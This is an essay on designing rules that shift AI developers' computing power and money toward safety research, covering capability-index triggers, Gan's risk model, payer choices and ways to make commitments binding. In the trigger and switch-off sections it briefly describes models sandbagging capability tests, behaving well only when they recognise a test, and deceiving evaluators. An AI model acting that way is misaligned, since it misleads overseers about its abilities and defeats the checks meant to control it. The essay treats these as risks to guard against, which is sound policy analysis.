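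However, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gives a 35–65% chance that such AI will arrive before 2028. The index would have to rise by more than 31 points a year to reach 210 by then. Either progress will be much faster than the trend, such AI will arrive at a lower score, or the forecast is wrong. The 205 trigger would probably come too late in the first case and might not come in time in the second.

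Progress faster than 14 points a year is plausible. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The public record rose from 162 in June 2026 to 174 in November, a rate of about 29 points a year. If 3 of those points came from changes in scoring, the rate was still about 22. Five months is a short period, but the results give little reason to rely on the 14-point rate.

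The table applies METR's range to the public index and adds an earlier trigger of 190.

| Points a year | 190 reached | 205 reached | 210 reached | From 205 to 210 | From 190 to 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | End of December 2027 | January 2029 | June 2029 | 4.3 months | 17 months |
| 18 (1.3 times) | September 2027 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3.3 months | 13 months |
| 28 (2 times) | June 2027 | December 2027 | February 2028 | 2.1 months | 8.6 months |
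| 42 (3 times) | March 2027 | August 2027 | September 2027 | 1.4 months | 5.7 months |

At double the pace, a trigger of 205 leaves about two months to find researchers, move chips and obtain results, while a trigger of 190 leaves almost nine. Gan's model also supports acting early. When the extra safety compute comes from customers, mostly near the start, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

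A designer can work backwards from the dangerous level. If that level is D, the index rises r points a year, resources take w months to put to work, and internal models are h months ahead of public ones, the trigger should be

T = D − r × (w + h) / 12 − m,

where m is a margin for measurement error. With D = 210, w = 9, h = 3 and m = 2.7, the trigger is about 193 at 14 points a year. At 28 points a year it is about 179, which the index would reach in January 2027.

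Some preparation takes so long that it needs funding now rather than at a future trigger. Clymer and colleagues estimated that most safety practices need more than two years. Two years before reaching 210, the index would be at 182 at the slower pace or 154 at the faster one. Gemini 3 Pro already reached 154 in November 2025.

Dean and Larsen avoid having to choose a score by starting on a fixed date. They estimate that capping the share of computing power for capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year. Developers cannot influence a date and nobody has to measure it, but it does not depend on how capable the models are. A rule could use both, releasing resources when the index reaches 190 or on 1 January 2028, whichever comes first. If the index kept rising by 14 points a year, it would reach 190 close to that date,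 so adding the date would make little difference to the timing. The date would also ensure that the resources were released if the index failed. If progress slowed, however, they would arrive earlier than necessary.

### False alarms, misses and combined indicators

A false alarm releases resources when the danger is not yet close. A miss leaves them locked up when it is. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, and p is the chance that the danger is close, releasing the resources is worthwhile when

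p > F / (F + M).

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the resources should be released once p passes 10%. The ratio could be higher for AI, because a loss of control might be irreversible.

The same reasoning gives the margin m. A 90% interval about seven points wide implies a standard error of about 2.1 points. If a model scores exactly at the level that matters, there is about a 50% chance that its true ability is at least that high. To act when the chance is 10%, the trigger has to be about 2.7 points below that level, which releases the money a little over two months earlier if scores rise by 14 points a year.

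Using several indicators can reduce errors, depending on how the rule combines them. Suppose each indicator misses a real danger 20% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of a miss | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two | 4% | 19% |
| Both of two | 36% | 1% |
| At least two of three | 10% | 3% |

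Extended Benefits and the pandemic bonds required all their conditions to hold, which protects the payer but makes the trigger more likely to fail when money is needed. Such a failure could be much worse in AI safety, so it is usually better to release resources when any one indicator crosses its threshold. Requiring two of three indicators is a reasonable compromise if false alarms would make developers abandon the rule.

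The failures of real indicators are correlated. The ECI and METR's time horizon both depend on how models perform in tests, so a model that held back could lower both. They can also give different measurements of the same change. Epoch AI found that growth in the top ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. It would be better to pair the ECI with an auditor's finding on dangerous capabilities inside the company, because the two would use different evidence. Training compute could serve as an early signal to test a model, but would not release funds by itself.

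### Steps and smooth schedules

A step trigger releases the whole increase at one index value. If a developer's safety share is 8% when the index is at 174 and jumps to 25% at 205, a rise from 204 to 205 moves another 17% of its computing power to safety. The developer then has a strong reason to dispute a single point, and the usual measurement error could decide whether the increase happens.

Under a smooth schedule between the same two values, the share would rise by about 0.55 percentage points for each point on the index, reaching almost 17% at 190. A three-point error would change the share by about 1.6 percentage points, so a revision or a slightly manipulated score would matter little. The resources would also start to move as soon as the index rose above 174, which gives people time to plan.

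A smooth schedule suits computing power and grants, with adjustments perhaps once a quarter, since moving chips every time Epoch revises a score would disrupt research. Staff and buildings come in larger pieces, because a company cannot hire a third of a security team or build a tenth of an isolated network. For these, a few large increases, triggered well before the indicator reaches the dangerous level, would work better.

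### What should switch the rule off

The Sahm reading falls once unemployment stops rising, but the record ECI score cannot fall. A rule that switched off when growth slowed would have the same weakness as Extended Benefits. If the index rose by 28 points a year for three years, growth would no longer be faster than in the preceding years, so a rule that compared it with those years would switch off when the models were most capable. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research avoids this by comparing progress with a fixed past period.

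A period without serious incidents is not enough either. If such incidents happen at random and average two a year, about 37% of six-month periods will have none. Developers may also hear of incidents months before the public does.

The main condition for switching off should be evidence that safety has caught up with capability. Outside evaluators could set the tests in advance and apply them to the developer's best internal model as well as the one on sale. The share of resources going to safety would start to fall after the model had passed twice, perhaps six months apart. A substantially more capable model would restart this process. A model that recognises tests may behave well only during them, which could end the release of resources too soon, so evaluators should also check records of its ordinary work. Resources are also released late if a model holds back on capability tests.

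A false alarm needs a separate rule for ending the extra spending. If Epoch revised the score that triggered the release, and the new score was below the trigger by more than the margin of error, the share could return to its earlier level without any safety tests. Extended Benefits limits rapid switching by normally keeping an extension in place for at least 13 weeks once it starts in a state. An AI rule would need a longer minimum, because researchers cannot finish much in 13 weeks, and a gradual reduction afterwards would let them complete their projects.

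## Deciding how much to release, when, and who pays

A trigger determines when the release of safety resources begins. A release rule must also specify how much is released and who gives it up. The amounts proposed for AI developers range from about 5% to about a third, but they are shares of different things, so they are hard to compare directly.

### The shares on offer

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. They described a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, although a company could meet the target and still spend twice as much on capabilities as on safety. The third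 would cover work on bias and defences against misuse as well as the control of advanced systems. They wanted regulation to tighten automatically when AI reached capability milestones and to relax if progress slowed, but they did not tie the one-third share to any milestone.

The AI Futures Project proposes reserving a minimum share of all computing power for safety research, starting near 5% and rising to about 25%. A second minimum would reserve about 70% for outside customers, leaving 5% for capability research once both are fully in force. The government would adjust both minimums as measured capabilities changed. Gan, whose model is explained more fully below, tests a constant safety share of 14.8% of all computing power.

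The table converts these proposals to a common basis. Where a proposal doesn't specify how much computing power goes to customers, it uses the starting split in Gan's model, which is 45% for customers and 55% for capability and safety research combined.

| Proposal | Share of all computing power | Share of research computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, a third of research budgets | 18% | 33% |
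| AI Futures Project, starting floor | 5% | 9% |
| AI Futures Project, later floor | 25% | 83% |
| Gan, constant share | 14.8% | 23% |

The later floor of 25% is a lower figure than a third, but it would give safety five-sixths of a developer's research computing power. Anthropic's estimate of 6% for one week in July 2026 also counted only research computing, so safety's share of the company's total computing power was lower.

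None of these numbers is based on an acceptable level of risk. The AI Futures Project offers its percentages as examples, and Gan's 14.8% is the most that customers can fund at a chosen cost to themselves.

### How quickly people can use the money

A developer can move chips between projects in days, but it needs months to hire and train researchers. According to figures Gan takes from Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, the company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion of a year earlier. If 5% had gone to safety throughout, safety spending would have grown from $70 million a quarter to $278 million. If the company had also raised the share to 15%, safety spending would have reached $834 million, 12 times the starting figure. Few research groups could grow that much in a year without wasting much of the money.

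A rapid rise in funding can cause problems when it stops, as it did in American science. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, and then held it almost flat. Universities had hired staff and built laboratories expecting more growth. Applications kept rising, and the share that won funding fell from around 30% to around 20% within a few years.

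A sudden increase in funding can also raise pay more than output. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that a significant part of extra US government spending on research went into higher wages, because the number of scientists and engineers changes slowly. He concluded that conventional estimates of the spending's effects might be 30–50% too high.

Some safety work can use additional computing power faster than this. Monitoring can use extra machine-hours as soon as the software works, and researchers may have experiments ready that they lacked the computing power to run. A release rule could supply these first and expand new research over the following months. If a team can double every six months without losing quality, it needs about nine and a half months to triple. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, a developer could also meet its floor by donating computing power to outside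 nonprofits that work on AI safety. That would bring in more researchers, although the nonprofits would have to recruit too.

### Saving before the need

Nearly all American states keep a rainy-day fund, which they build up in good years and draw on when revenue falls, so that they have to make fewer cuts to meet balanced-budget rules. Michigan wrote a formula for its fund in 1977. When the state's inflation-adjusted personal income grows by more than 2% in a year, the formula calls for depositing a share of general revenue equal to the growth above 2%. When income falls, it allows the state to withdraw a share of general revenue equal to the percentage fall. With general revenue of $10 billion, 4% growth means a deposit of $200 million, and a 1% fall allows a withdrawal of $100 million. The legislature still has to approve each transfer, and it has often departed from the formula.

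Most of these funds were far too small for the recession that began in December 2007. The typical state had saved about 5% of a year's general spending, while the states' combined budget gap for fiscal year 2010 was nearly 30%. Even a large fund can go unused. In 2011, Texas legislators cut school funding by more than $5 billion over two years while leaving about $6 billion in the state's fund, which they could spend only with a three-fifths or two-thirds majority.

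A state can save because its revenue is high when the need for support is low. For an AI developer, revenue and the need for safety work tend to rise together, so if the developer waited for a good year to make deposits, it would be saving when it ought to be spending. It would have to build the fund before the trigger, while its models are weaker and its income is smaller.

It would also have to decide what to save. Unused computing time can't be stored, but money can, and it may buy more chips later. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI chips were becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective each year. At that rate, $100 million held for two years would buy as much computing as $196 million would have bought at the start. But researchers could become more expensive in that time, especially if every developer's trigger goes off at about the same time.

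A developer could instead lend its safety computing power to customers now and owe it back later. If the debt is fixed in machine-hours, it will shrink as a share of the company's growing total. For example, if total computing power doubles every six months, 5% of today's machine-hours will be only 1.25% of the total in a year. OpenAI's 2023 pledge had the same weakness because it was a share of a fixed stock. A debt set as a percentage of total computing power at repayment would grow with the company.

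Research results may be the best thing to store, because a method for detecting sabotage can protect every later AI model it still works on. Gan's model depends on this idea.

### Gan's model, step by step

The model covers a period that would last 18 months at full speed. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the developer's total computing power grows eightfold, and the developer keeps using 50% of it for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers.

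Stronger models also speed up capability research, by a factor of ten over the whole period for the same computing power, so capability rises slowly at first and then very fast. By Gan's formulas, it reaches the halfway point of its scale only in month 15.

Meanwhile, safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S. If s is the safety share, the stock grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)).

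The first ½ in the bracket is the learning that needs no dedicated computing power. After 18 months, S reaches 1.55 with a 5% share and 2.11 with a 14.8% share. Knowledge multiplies every risk by e^(−S), so the extra 0.56 makes the risk at the end of the period 43% lower than with the 5% share.

Half of the full-speed risk of losing control comes from time spent using models at each level of capability. The other half comes from the advances themselves, and going slower doesn't reduce it. Three-quarters of the full-speed risk falls in the second half of the capability scale, which means roughly the last three months. If the monthly risks add up to H, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is

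1 − e^(−H).

At full speed H is about 1.39, which gives 75%.

A regulator then chooses the shares that make H as small as possible, within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the developer. Customers may lose no more than a set percentage of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months. In the main case this is 11.5%, or about two months' worth.

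In the model, the value customers get from computing power grows with the square root of the amount they receive, so each extra unit is worth less to them than the one before. Reducing their share from 45% to 35.2%, a cut of more than a fifth, therefore lowers that value by 11.5%. The 9.8 percentage points they give up raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8%.

The table shows the chance of catastrophe when customers fund all the extra safety work. The last column gives Gan's best schedule of up to 12 stages, which moves most of the sacrifice towards the start.

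| Service value customers lose | Constant safety share | Risk with a constant share | Risk with front-loaded safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 31% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| 69.1% | 46% | 31.2% | 30.0% |

These percentages follow from assumed judgments and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 75%, and the 40% he assigns to a 12-month pause, from an example by the AI Futures Project, which described itself as highly uncertain. If the pause lowered the risk to 30% instead of 40%, front-loaded safety would lower it to 43%. If the pause lowered it only to 50%, front-loaded safety would lower it to 58%. With a full-speed risk of 10%, front-loading would reduce the risk to 5.3%.

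Comparisons between rows are more informative than the values in any one row. In this model, safety spending has steeply diminishing returns. The first 9.8 percentage points of safety spending reduce the risk by about 17 points, and the next 16 reduce it by about the same amount. The last 15 reduce it by only 10 and leave customers with 4% of the computing power.

### Customers or capability research

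Customers are worse off whether the computing power for safety is taken from capability research or from them. Taking it from capability research delays progress, so customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the period is over. Taking it from customers does not delay progress, but they get less service during the 18 months.

Starting from the 14.8% safety share, each further percentage point that Gan takes from capability research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. It also reduces the total risk by 25% more than a point taken from customers, because safety researchers have longer to learn before each new capability arrives. Whether this is worth the delay depends on what happens to the freed chips:

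- If customers can use all of them immediately, their share jumps to 95% at the end. Delay is then expensive, and customers are the cheaper source of safety computing power.
- If customers can't use any of them, their share stays at 45%. Delay then costs little, and capability research should contribute.

The break-even customer share after the period ends is 63.5%. When customers can't use the freed chips, Gan's best constant split is 40.7% for capability research, 14.3% for safety and 45% for customers. This split lowers the risk to 54.8%, about three points below the 57.7% that customers could achieve alone.

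The answer also changes as customers give up more. Each further unit of lost services hurts them more than the last, so once the permitted loss passes about 30%, capability research becomes the less harmful source, even if customers can use every freed chip.

The result depends heavily on capability research's initial share of computing power. When that share is large, removing one percentage point takes away a smaller proportion of the research effort, so it causes less delay. Gan finds that if the share is above 64%, the computing power should come from capability research, regardless of what customers can do with the freed chips. If it is below 42%, the computing power should come from customers, even if they can't use any of the freed chips.

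According to published accounts, some companies are above the upper limit and others are below it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for users. These figures rest on press reports, and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative. It inferred the $2.7 billion from revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch could use the detailed accounts they published when they went public in January 2026.

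| Company and period | Share of computing spending on research | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | Estimate cited by Gan |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | Estimate cited by Gan |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Up to 73% or more | Company filing, cited by Gan |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 79% | Company accounts, from Epoch AI |
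| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 95% | Company accounts, from Epoch AI |

The filing behind Anthropic's 2026 figure shows that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's computing spending, but the remaining 73% or more includes free users and internal use as well as research. Gan concludes from these accounts that extra computing power for safety should come from slowing capability work, though he accepts that the true research share could be below 64%. Anthropic also told investors that demand had historically exceeded its capacity, so customers were already getting less computing power than they wanted.

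Z.ai spent $183 million on computing for research and $9 million on serving users. It couldn't raise its safety share by ten percentage points just by diverting computing from users, because serving them took less than 5% of the total.

Gan's conclusions depend heavily on how much customers value extra service. If its value grows with the fourth root of the amount they get instead of the square root, taking computing power from customers hurts them more, and it should come from capability research in every case. If value grows almost in proportion to the amount, the computing power should come from customers. Gan treats this as a choice about how to value services. The limited evidence he cites, on how buyers respond to the price of using language models, suggests that the value of extra service falls off quickly, which would favour taking the computing power from research.

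The model has no prices, so it doesn't show who bears the financial cost. A developer that serves fewer customers might raise its prices, or its shareholders might accept lower revenue.

Governments could also pay, but they could cover little of the computing. The extra £120 million that Britain gave its AI Security Institute in October 2026 would cover roughly 3% of what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a quarter. Public money goes further on staff and outside testing. Bengio and colleagues also suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes one that meets a stated standard. An advance market commitment releases money when safety work succeeds, whereas a capability trigger releases it when the work becomes necessary.

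A tax could move the cost back to developers. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof proposes a progressive tax on the computing power developers use for research and development, with a hard cap above it. The main purpose is to slow progress, but the revenue could pay for work that reduces risk. A tax makes the cost to companies fairly predictable and leaves the slowdown uncertain, while a cap does the reverse. The drawback for a safety budget is that revenue would fall if the tax discouraged research.

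### Early or late

Gan's best 12-stage schedule in the main case starts with more than a third of all computing power on safety. It lowers that share at each stage until it is back at 5% halfway up the capability scale. That point comes in month 15, so safety gets more than 5% for most of the period. A schedule with only one change does almost as well, leaving a risk of 52.1%. It allocates 25.8% to safety until about month 12 and 5% after that.

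There are two reasons to spend in this order. Knowledge gained early protects against all the danger still to come, most of which arrives in the last three months. Early safety work also takes less from customers, because a percentage point of customer share is worth about 8.5 times as much by the end of the period, when the developer has more chips and better models.

Most proposed release rules instead put more of the spending later. The AI Futures Project's floor rises over time, and ptd's proposal asks for 25% only once the Epoch Capabilities Index reaches 205. Part of this conflict is about when the period starts. Gan's period begins when AI can automate software engineering, so a trigger set at or before that milestone could release a large amount at once, and the share would then fall according to his schedule. If the index rises by 14 points a year and Gan's period ends at a score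 of about 210, the period begins at about 189. The index would then reach ptd's threshold of 205 in month 14, after the extra spending in Gan's one-change schedule has ended.

Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when to slow capability research. The AI Futures Project argues that time gained late is worth more, because the danger of going too fast is greater then and smarter AI systems can help with safety research and governance. It criticises constant limits on research computing because they gain most of their extra time at relatively low levels of capability. A developer could accept this argument for slowing down late and still spend heavily on safety from the start. But Gan's schedules conflict with it, because where they cut capability research substantially, they cut it most at the beginning.

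felipecalerof sides with the AI Futures Project on the value of late time. Safety work pays off most, on this view, in a "critical window" just before a capability becomes dangerous, when researchers can experiment on models close to the ones they fear. A six-month pause before the window would gain nothing inside it. Chips and training methods would go on improving during the pause, so developers would advance faster afterwards and might pass through the window in less time than if they had never paused. The essay therefore favours adjustable limits that begin before the window and last until the preparation is done. It supports this with illustrative curves, not data, and grants that nobody will know exactly where the window is, even from inside it.

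Gan's framework includes the same rebound but can count it as a benefit. If developers cross the dangerous levels faster after an early pause, they spend less time exposed to the risks of using models at those levels. They also lose working time, which is felipecalerof's concern. Which effect is larger depends on how much useful work people and AI systems can do during those months.

Several other assumptions separate the two positions:

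Gan assumes that stronger models make capability research ten times faster but don't change the productivity of safety research. Many people at AI companies expect AI to speed up both. Higher safety productivity late in the period would favour later spending, but the increase would have to be very large to overturn Gan's result. On his full-speed path, the best ratio of safety to customer computing power would still fall even if safety research became ten times more productive, because customers' computing power gains value so quickly.

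In the main case, learning depends on the percentage of computing power that safety receives, not the amount. Researchers learn as much from a 5% share in month 18 as in month 1, although the later share contains eight times as many machine-hours. This assumption makes late safety work look like poor value. If the part of safety research that uses computing power grew with the square root of the developer's total, growth in computing power would no longer favour early spending, but the advantage of learning before the danger arrives would remain.

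The main case also assumes that what researchers learn from early models works equally well on later ones. In one set of variants, early knowledge instead loses half its protective value by the end of the period. Gan tests 13 versions of safety research, and the best ratio of safety to customer computing power can rise over time in only one of them, which combines this loss with a threefold rise in productivity.

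**When the danger ends.** Gan's period ends when AI surpasses top human experts, and in the main case the risk ends then too. Cotton-Barratt expects the need for safety investment to peak after that point. If so, the share should not fall back to 5% before the period ends. But Cotton-Barratt also warns that safety work for the first human-level systems can't wait, because those systems are the first to pose an appreciable risk.

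Gan's hypothetical developer can raise its safety share from 5% to more than a third on the first day. A real developer would already need to have hired the researchers and designed the experiments, so the more slowly a safety team can grow, the earlier its funding has to begin.

Politics is another reason to start early. The AI Futures Project notes that a government planning to wait might change its mind, or might recognise the milestone only after more dangerous ones have passed. It therefore recommends an immediate trial of a safety minimum of roughly 5–20%, although it thinks late time is worth more. A trial would also show how much computing power safety researchers can use well, which none of these models can show.

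A designer could adopt Gan's early start but not the early finish. The share would rise to about 25% at the trigger, with staff already in place, and stay there until the models passed their safety tests. In Gan's model, customers would lose about 27% of the value of their services if the share stayed at 25.8% for the full 18 months, compared with 11.5% if it dropped back after a year. Accepting the larger loss would protect against early knowledge going out of date.

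## Making the commitment hold and checking where the resources go

A developer can adopt a rule with a sensible trigger and amount, then abandon it when the trigger is met. By then its chips will be worth more to it than when it made the promise, and its managers may sincerely believe that circumstances have changed. The rule therefore needs a deterrent against breaking it, and outsiders need a way to see where the resources went.

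### Promises that come due

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) explains why even honest governments break promises. In one example, a government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. But once houses are standing, dams become the best policy, even though the government's aims have not changed. People foresee this, so they build. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best plan today but includes an action that will not be the best choice when the time comes.

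Patents have the same problem. A government wants to promise inventors a monopoly, but once a new drug exists, patients would be better off if any company could make it. Inventors trust the promise anyway, largely because courts enforce patents as legal rights and a minister can't cancel one when it becomes inconvenient.

A safety commitment also brings many of its benefits early. A developer that promises to move 10% of its computing power to safety when the ECI reaches 190 may gain recruits, investors' confidence and lighter regulation straight away. By the time the index reaches that level, the developer already has those benefits, and keeping the promise means giving up chips it could use to serve customers or train its next model.

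Reputation gives the developer some reason to keep its word. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. Suppose that breaking a promise saves a company an amount c once, but costs it b in every later year because fewer people trust it. If it values next year's money at a fraction δ of this year's, it keeps the promise when

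c < b × δ / (1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, the right side is 9b, so reputation can make managers keep a fairly expensive promise. But if managers see a 50% chance each year that the race between developers will be decided, making a good reputation worthless to them from then on, δ falls to 0.45 and the right side to about 0.8b. Reputation would be weakest when the most dangerous capabilities are close, which is when most release rules would take effect.

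### Permanent law and yearly budgets

American pensions and regular unemployment benefits rest on permanent law. They continue until Congress passes a new law, which needs a majority in both houses, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Most agency budgets last only a year. If Congress does nothing, pensions are still paid but agencies run out of money, as many did for 43 days in autumn 2025. Putting a safety budget in permanent law would make it hard to cut, for the same reasons that new spending is hard to pass.

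Even a permanent rule can fail if it hurts a well-organised group. In 1972 Congress linked pensions to prices, and the link still operates. In 1997 it adopted a formula to limit what Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, paid doctors. When the formula began to require cuts, doctors knew exactly what each one would cost them, while taxpayers hardly noticed what they would save. Congress allowed one cut, postponed the rest 17 times and repealed the formula in 2015.

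A compute floor is more like the Medicare formula than the pension link, since a few companies would pay for it and the benefit would be spread over the whole public. A designer could give the rule some defenders by naming the recipients in advance. Universities and outside testing groups with five-year contracts would know what they stood to lose if a developer or a legislature backed out. But they would defend the payments just as hard if the research turned out to be useless.

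### If-then policies and their revision

Developers' own commitments mostly take the if-then form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how a complete policy of this type would work. The company first works out how a model could cause harm and how much risk it will accept. It then sets one threshold for a measure of danger, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge, and another for a measure of protection, such as the share of attempted misuse that its filters stop. When the model crosses the danger threshold, the company must meet the protection threshold or pause development or deployment.

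Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. The commitment worked as it should in May 2025, when Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, without waiting to establish that the model had crossed the threshold. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by some sophisticated insiders.

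The third version, from February 2026, dropped the promise to stop whenever safeguards were not ready. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do, and added public risk reports and the dated goals of its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic explained that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that stopping while rivals continued would help nobody.

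Time inconsistency explains part of this revision. In 2023 a pause was a remote possibility, but by 2026 Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers by pausing. The company had also learned how hard the tests were to interpret, and a fixed policy would not have reflected that. An outsider can't easily tell how much each reason contributed, because the company that benefits from a revision also writes the explanation.

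Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the policies of 12 developers in December 2025, before the third version of Anthropic's policy. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most of them could improve a great deal by copying each other. The gap between the median and the score for combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% compared with 75%.

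The scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. Industries with decades of practice are also a high standard for a young one. The wording is perhaps more revealing than the scores. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as a pause, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. Several companies measure their risk against their competitors', so they could all lower their standards together without breaking their policies.

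A release rule could avoid some of these weaknesses because it is easier to write precisely. "At ECI 190, safety compute rises to 18% within 30 days" leaves much less to interpret than a promise of adequate safeguards. But a developer could meet such a rule in full and still have poor safeguards.

### A speed limit that a regulator would keep

Regulators can be time-inconsistent too. They may announce a strict rule and relax it once companies have invested billions. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask which rules a regulator would still want to apply later if nothing forced it to.

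In the model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society. People learn which it is by using it more widely and by waiting, but the company may know more than the regulator. The company also bears less of the harm than society does, or captures more of the gains. The regulator can tax any path the company takes or forbid parts of it.

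Under an adaptive speed limit, a company pays nothing up to a cap and may not exceed it. The cap for each date is the level the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows by then. A hypothetical limit for AI might allow models up to ECI 180 until July and up to 187 after that, but stay at 180 if tests showed that models at that level deceived their evaluators.

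The paper's first theorem is that this policy gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however much more it favours scaling up than society does. Intuitively, if a company stays below the cap despite being keener to scale up than the regulator, it must have learned something that makes waiting worthwhile, and society benefits from its caution. The regulator therefore never does worse than it would by steering the technology using its own information.

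The second theorem shows that, with a finite number of technology levels, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that is also time-consistent. This means the regulator could never later switch to a policy that does at least as well in every case and better in some. Other policies with the same guarantee have the same cap, but add payments that give the company more reason to move up towards it. The regulator would later prefer to flatten those payments, because society would then benefit if the company stopped early.

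The theorem is about a cap on scaling, not an amount of safety spending. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider an extension in which a dangerous technology can become safe while everyone waits, for example through safety research. The chance of that depends on time and the scale of the technology but not on money, so in this extension a slow developer that spent nothing on safety would look the same as one that spent a third of its budget.

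A regulator could connect the two by raising the cap only after a developer's best model had passed its safety tests. A developer that wanted to advance would then have a reason to pay for safety work, and nobody would have to guess the right share. The theorems don't prove this version would work, because they leave out the developer's decision about how much to spend on safety. They also leave out rival countries and elections, and a new government with different aims might abandon a speed limit that the old one would have kept.

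### Two promises that can conflict

A regulator or developer may also break a promise because it was never possible to keep. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a government can promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline for each capability milestone.

In Gan's scenario, the ceiling requires 17.2 months of all-out safety research and the deadline allows 30 months, a ratio of 0.57. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan estimates, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

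He also constructs a policy, "learn-then-replay", that can keep both if productivity is only slightly above that minimum. The developer stops capability research for up to 12 months and puts all its computing power into safety. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so when it restarts, one-eighth of the new total can do the capability research that half of the old total would have done a year earlier. It therefore repeats its original path exactly 12 months late, with up to seven-eighths of its computing power free for safety.

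This needs safety research to be at most 21% more productive than the minimum, or about 0.69 times as productive as Gan estimates. At that level it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers would lose 13% of the value of their services over five years, but they would lose all of it in the first two. If safety research is as productive as Gan estimates, the version with the smallest loss to customers pauses for 7.5 months and reduces the five-year value by 4.1%. Like his other results, these rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk.

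The arithmetic works, but it is hard to believe that any company would turn away every customer for two years to keep an earlier promise. A commitment to a fixed share of computing power is less ambitious and easier to keep. A developer can allocate 15% of its chips even if safety research disappoints, but it can't achieve a chosen level of risk just by deciding to. Under a fixed share, the risk depends on how productive the research turns out to be, whereas a ceiling on risk holds it steady and lets the delay grow.

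Gan points out that a pause cannot repair an earlier breach of the ceiling, so a developer that discovers in month 12 that it exceeded the ceiling in month 10 has already failed.

### Ways to bind a developer

| Instrument | Cost of breaking it | Who could still undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Fines or court orders | The legislature |
| Licence condition | Loss of permission to train or sell a model | The regulator, by granting a waiver |
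| Contract | Damages or higher interest | The parties, if they all agree |
| Money held by a third party | The developer has already paid | The trustee, within the terms of the trust |

A statute would bind rivals too, which answers Kaplan's objection to stopping alone. But it is also the slowest option to pass and the hardest to correct. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor that states could exceed in most areas. A national minimum share would then leave California free to require more.

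A licence can be more specific. A regulator could refuse permission to train a model until the developer had hired a security team of a given size. The legislature has to create the licence first, and the regulator needs enough expertise to judge the developer's plan and enough independence to refuse a large company.

A contract needs somebody who wants to enforce it. Bond investors already accept payments tied to published targets. When the Italian utility Enel missed an emissions target for 2023, the interest rate on the bonds tied to it rose by 0.25 percentage points. A developer could borrow at an interest rate that rises if its audited safety share falls below a promised level. But on $1 billion of debt, 0.25 points is only $2.5 million a year, and the penalty has to be larger than what the developer would save by breaking the promise. Lenders may also prefer a borrower that earns more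 to one that spends more on safety.

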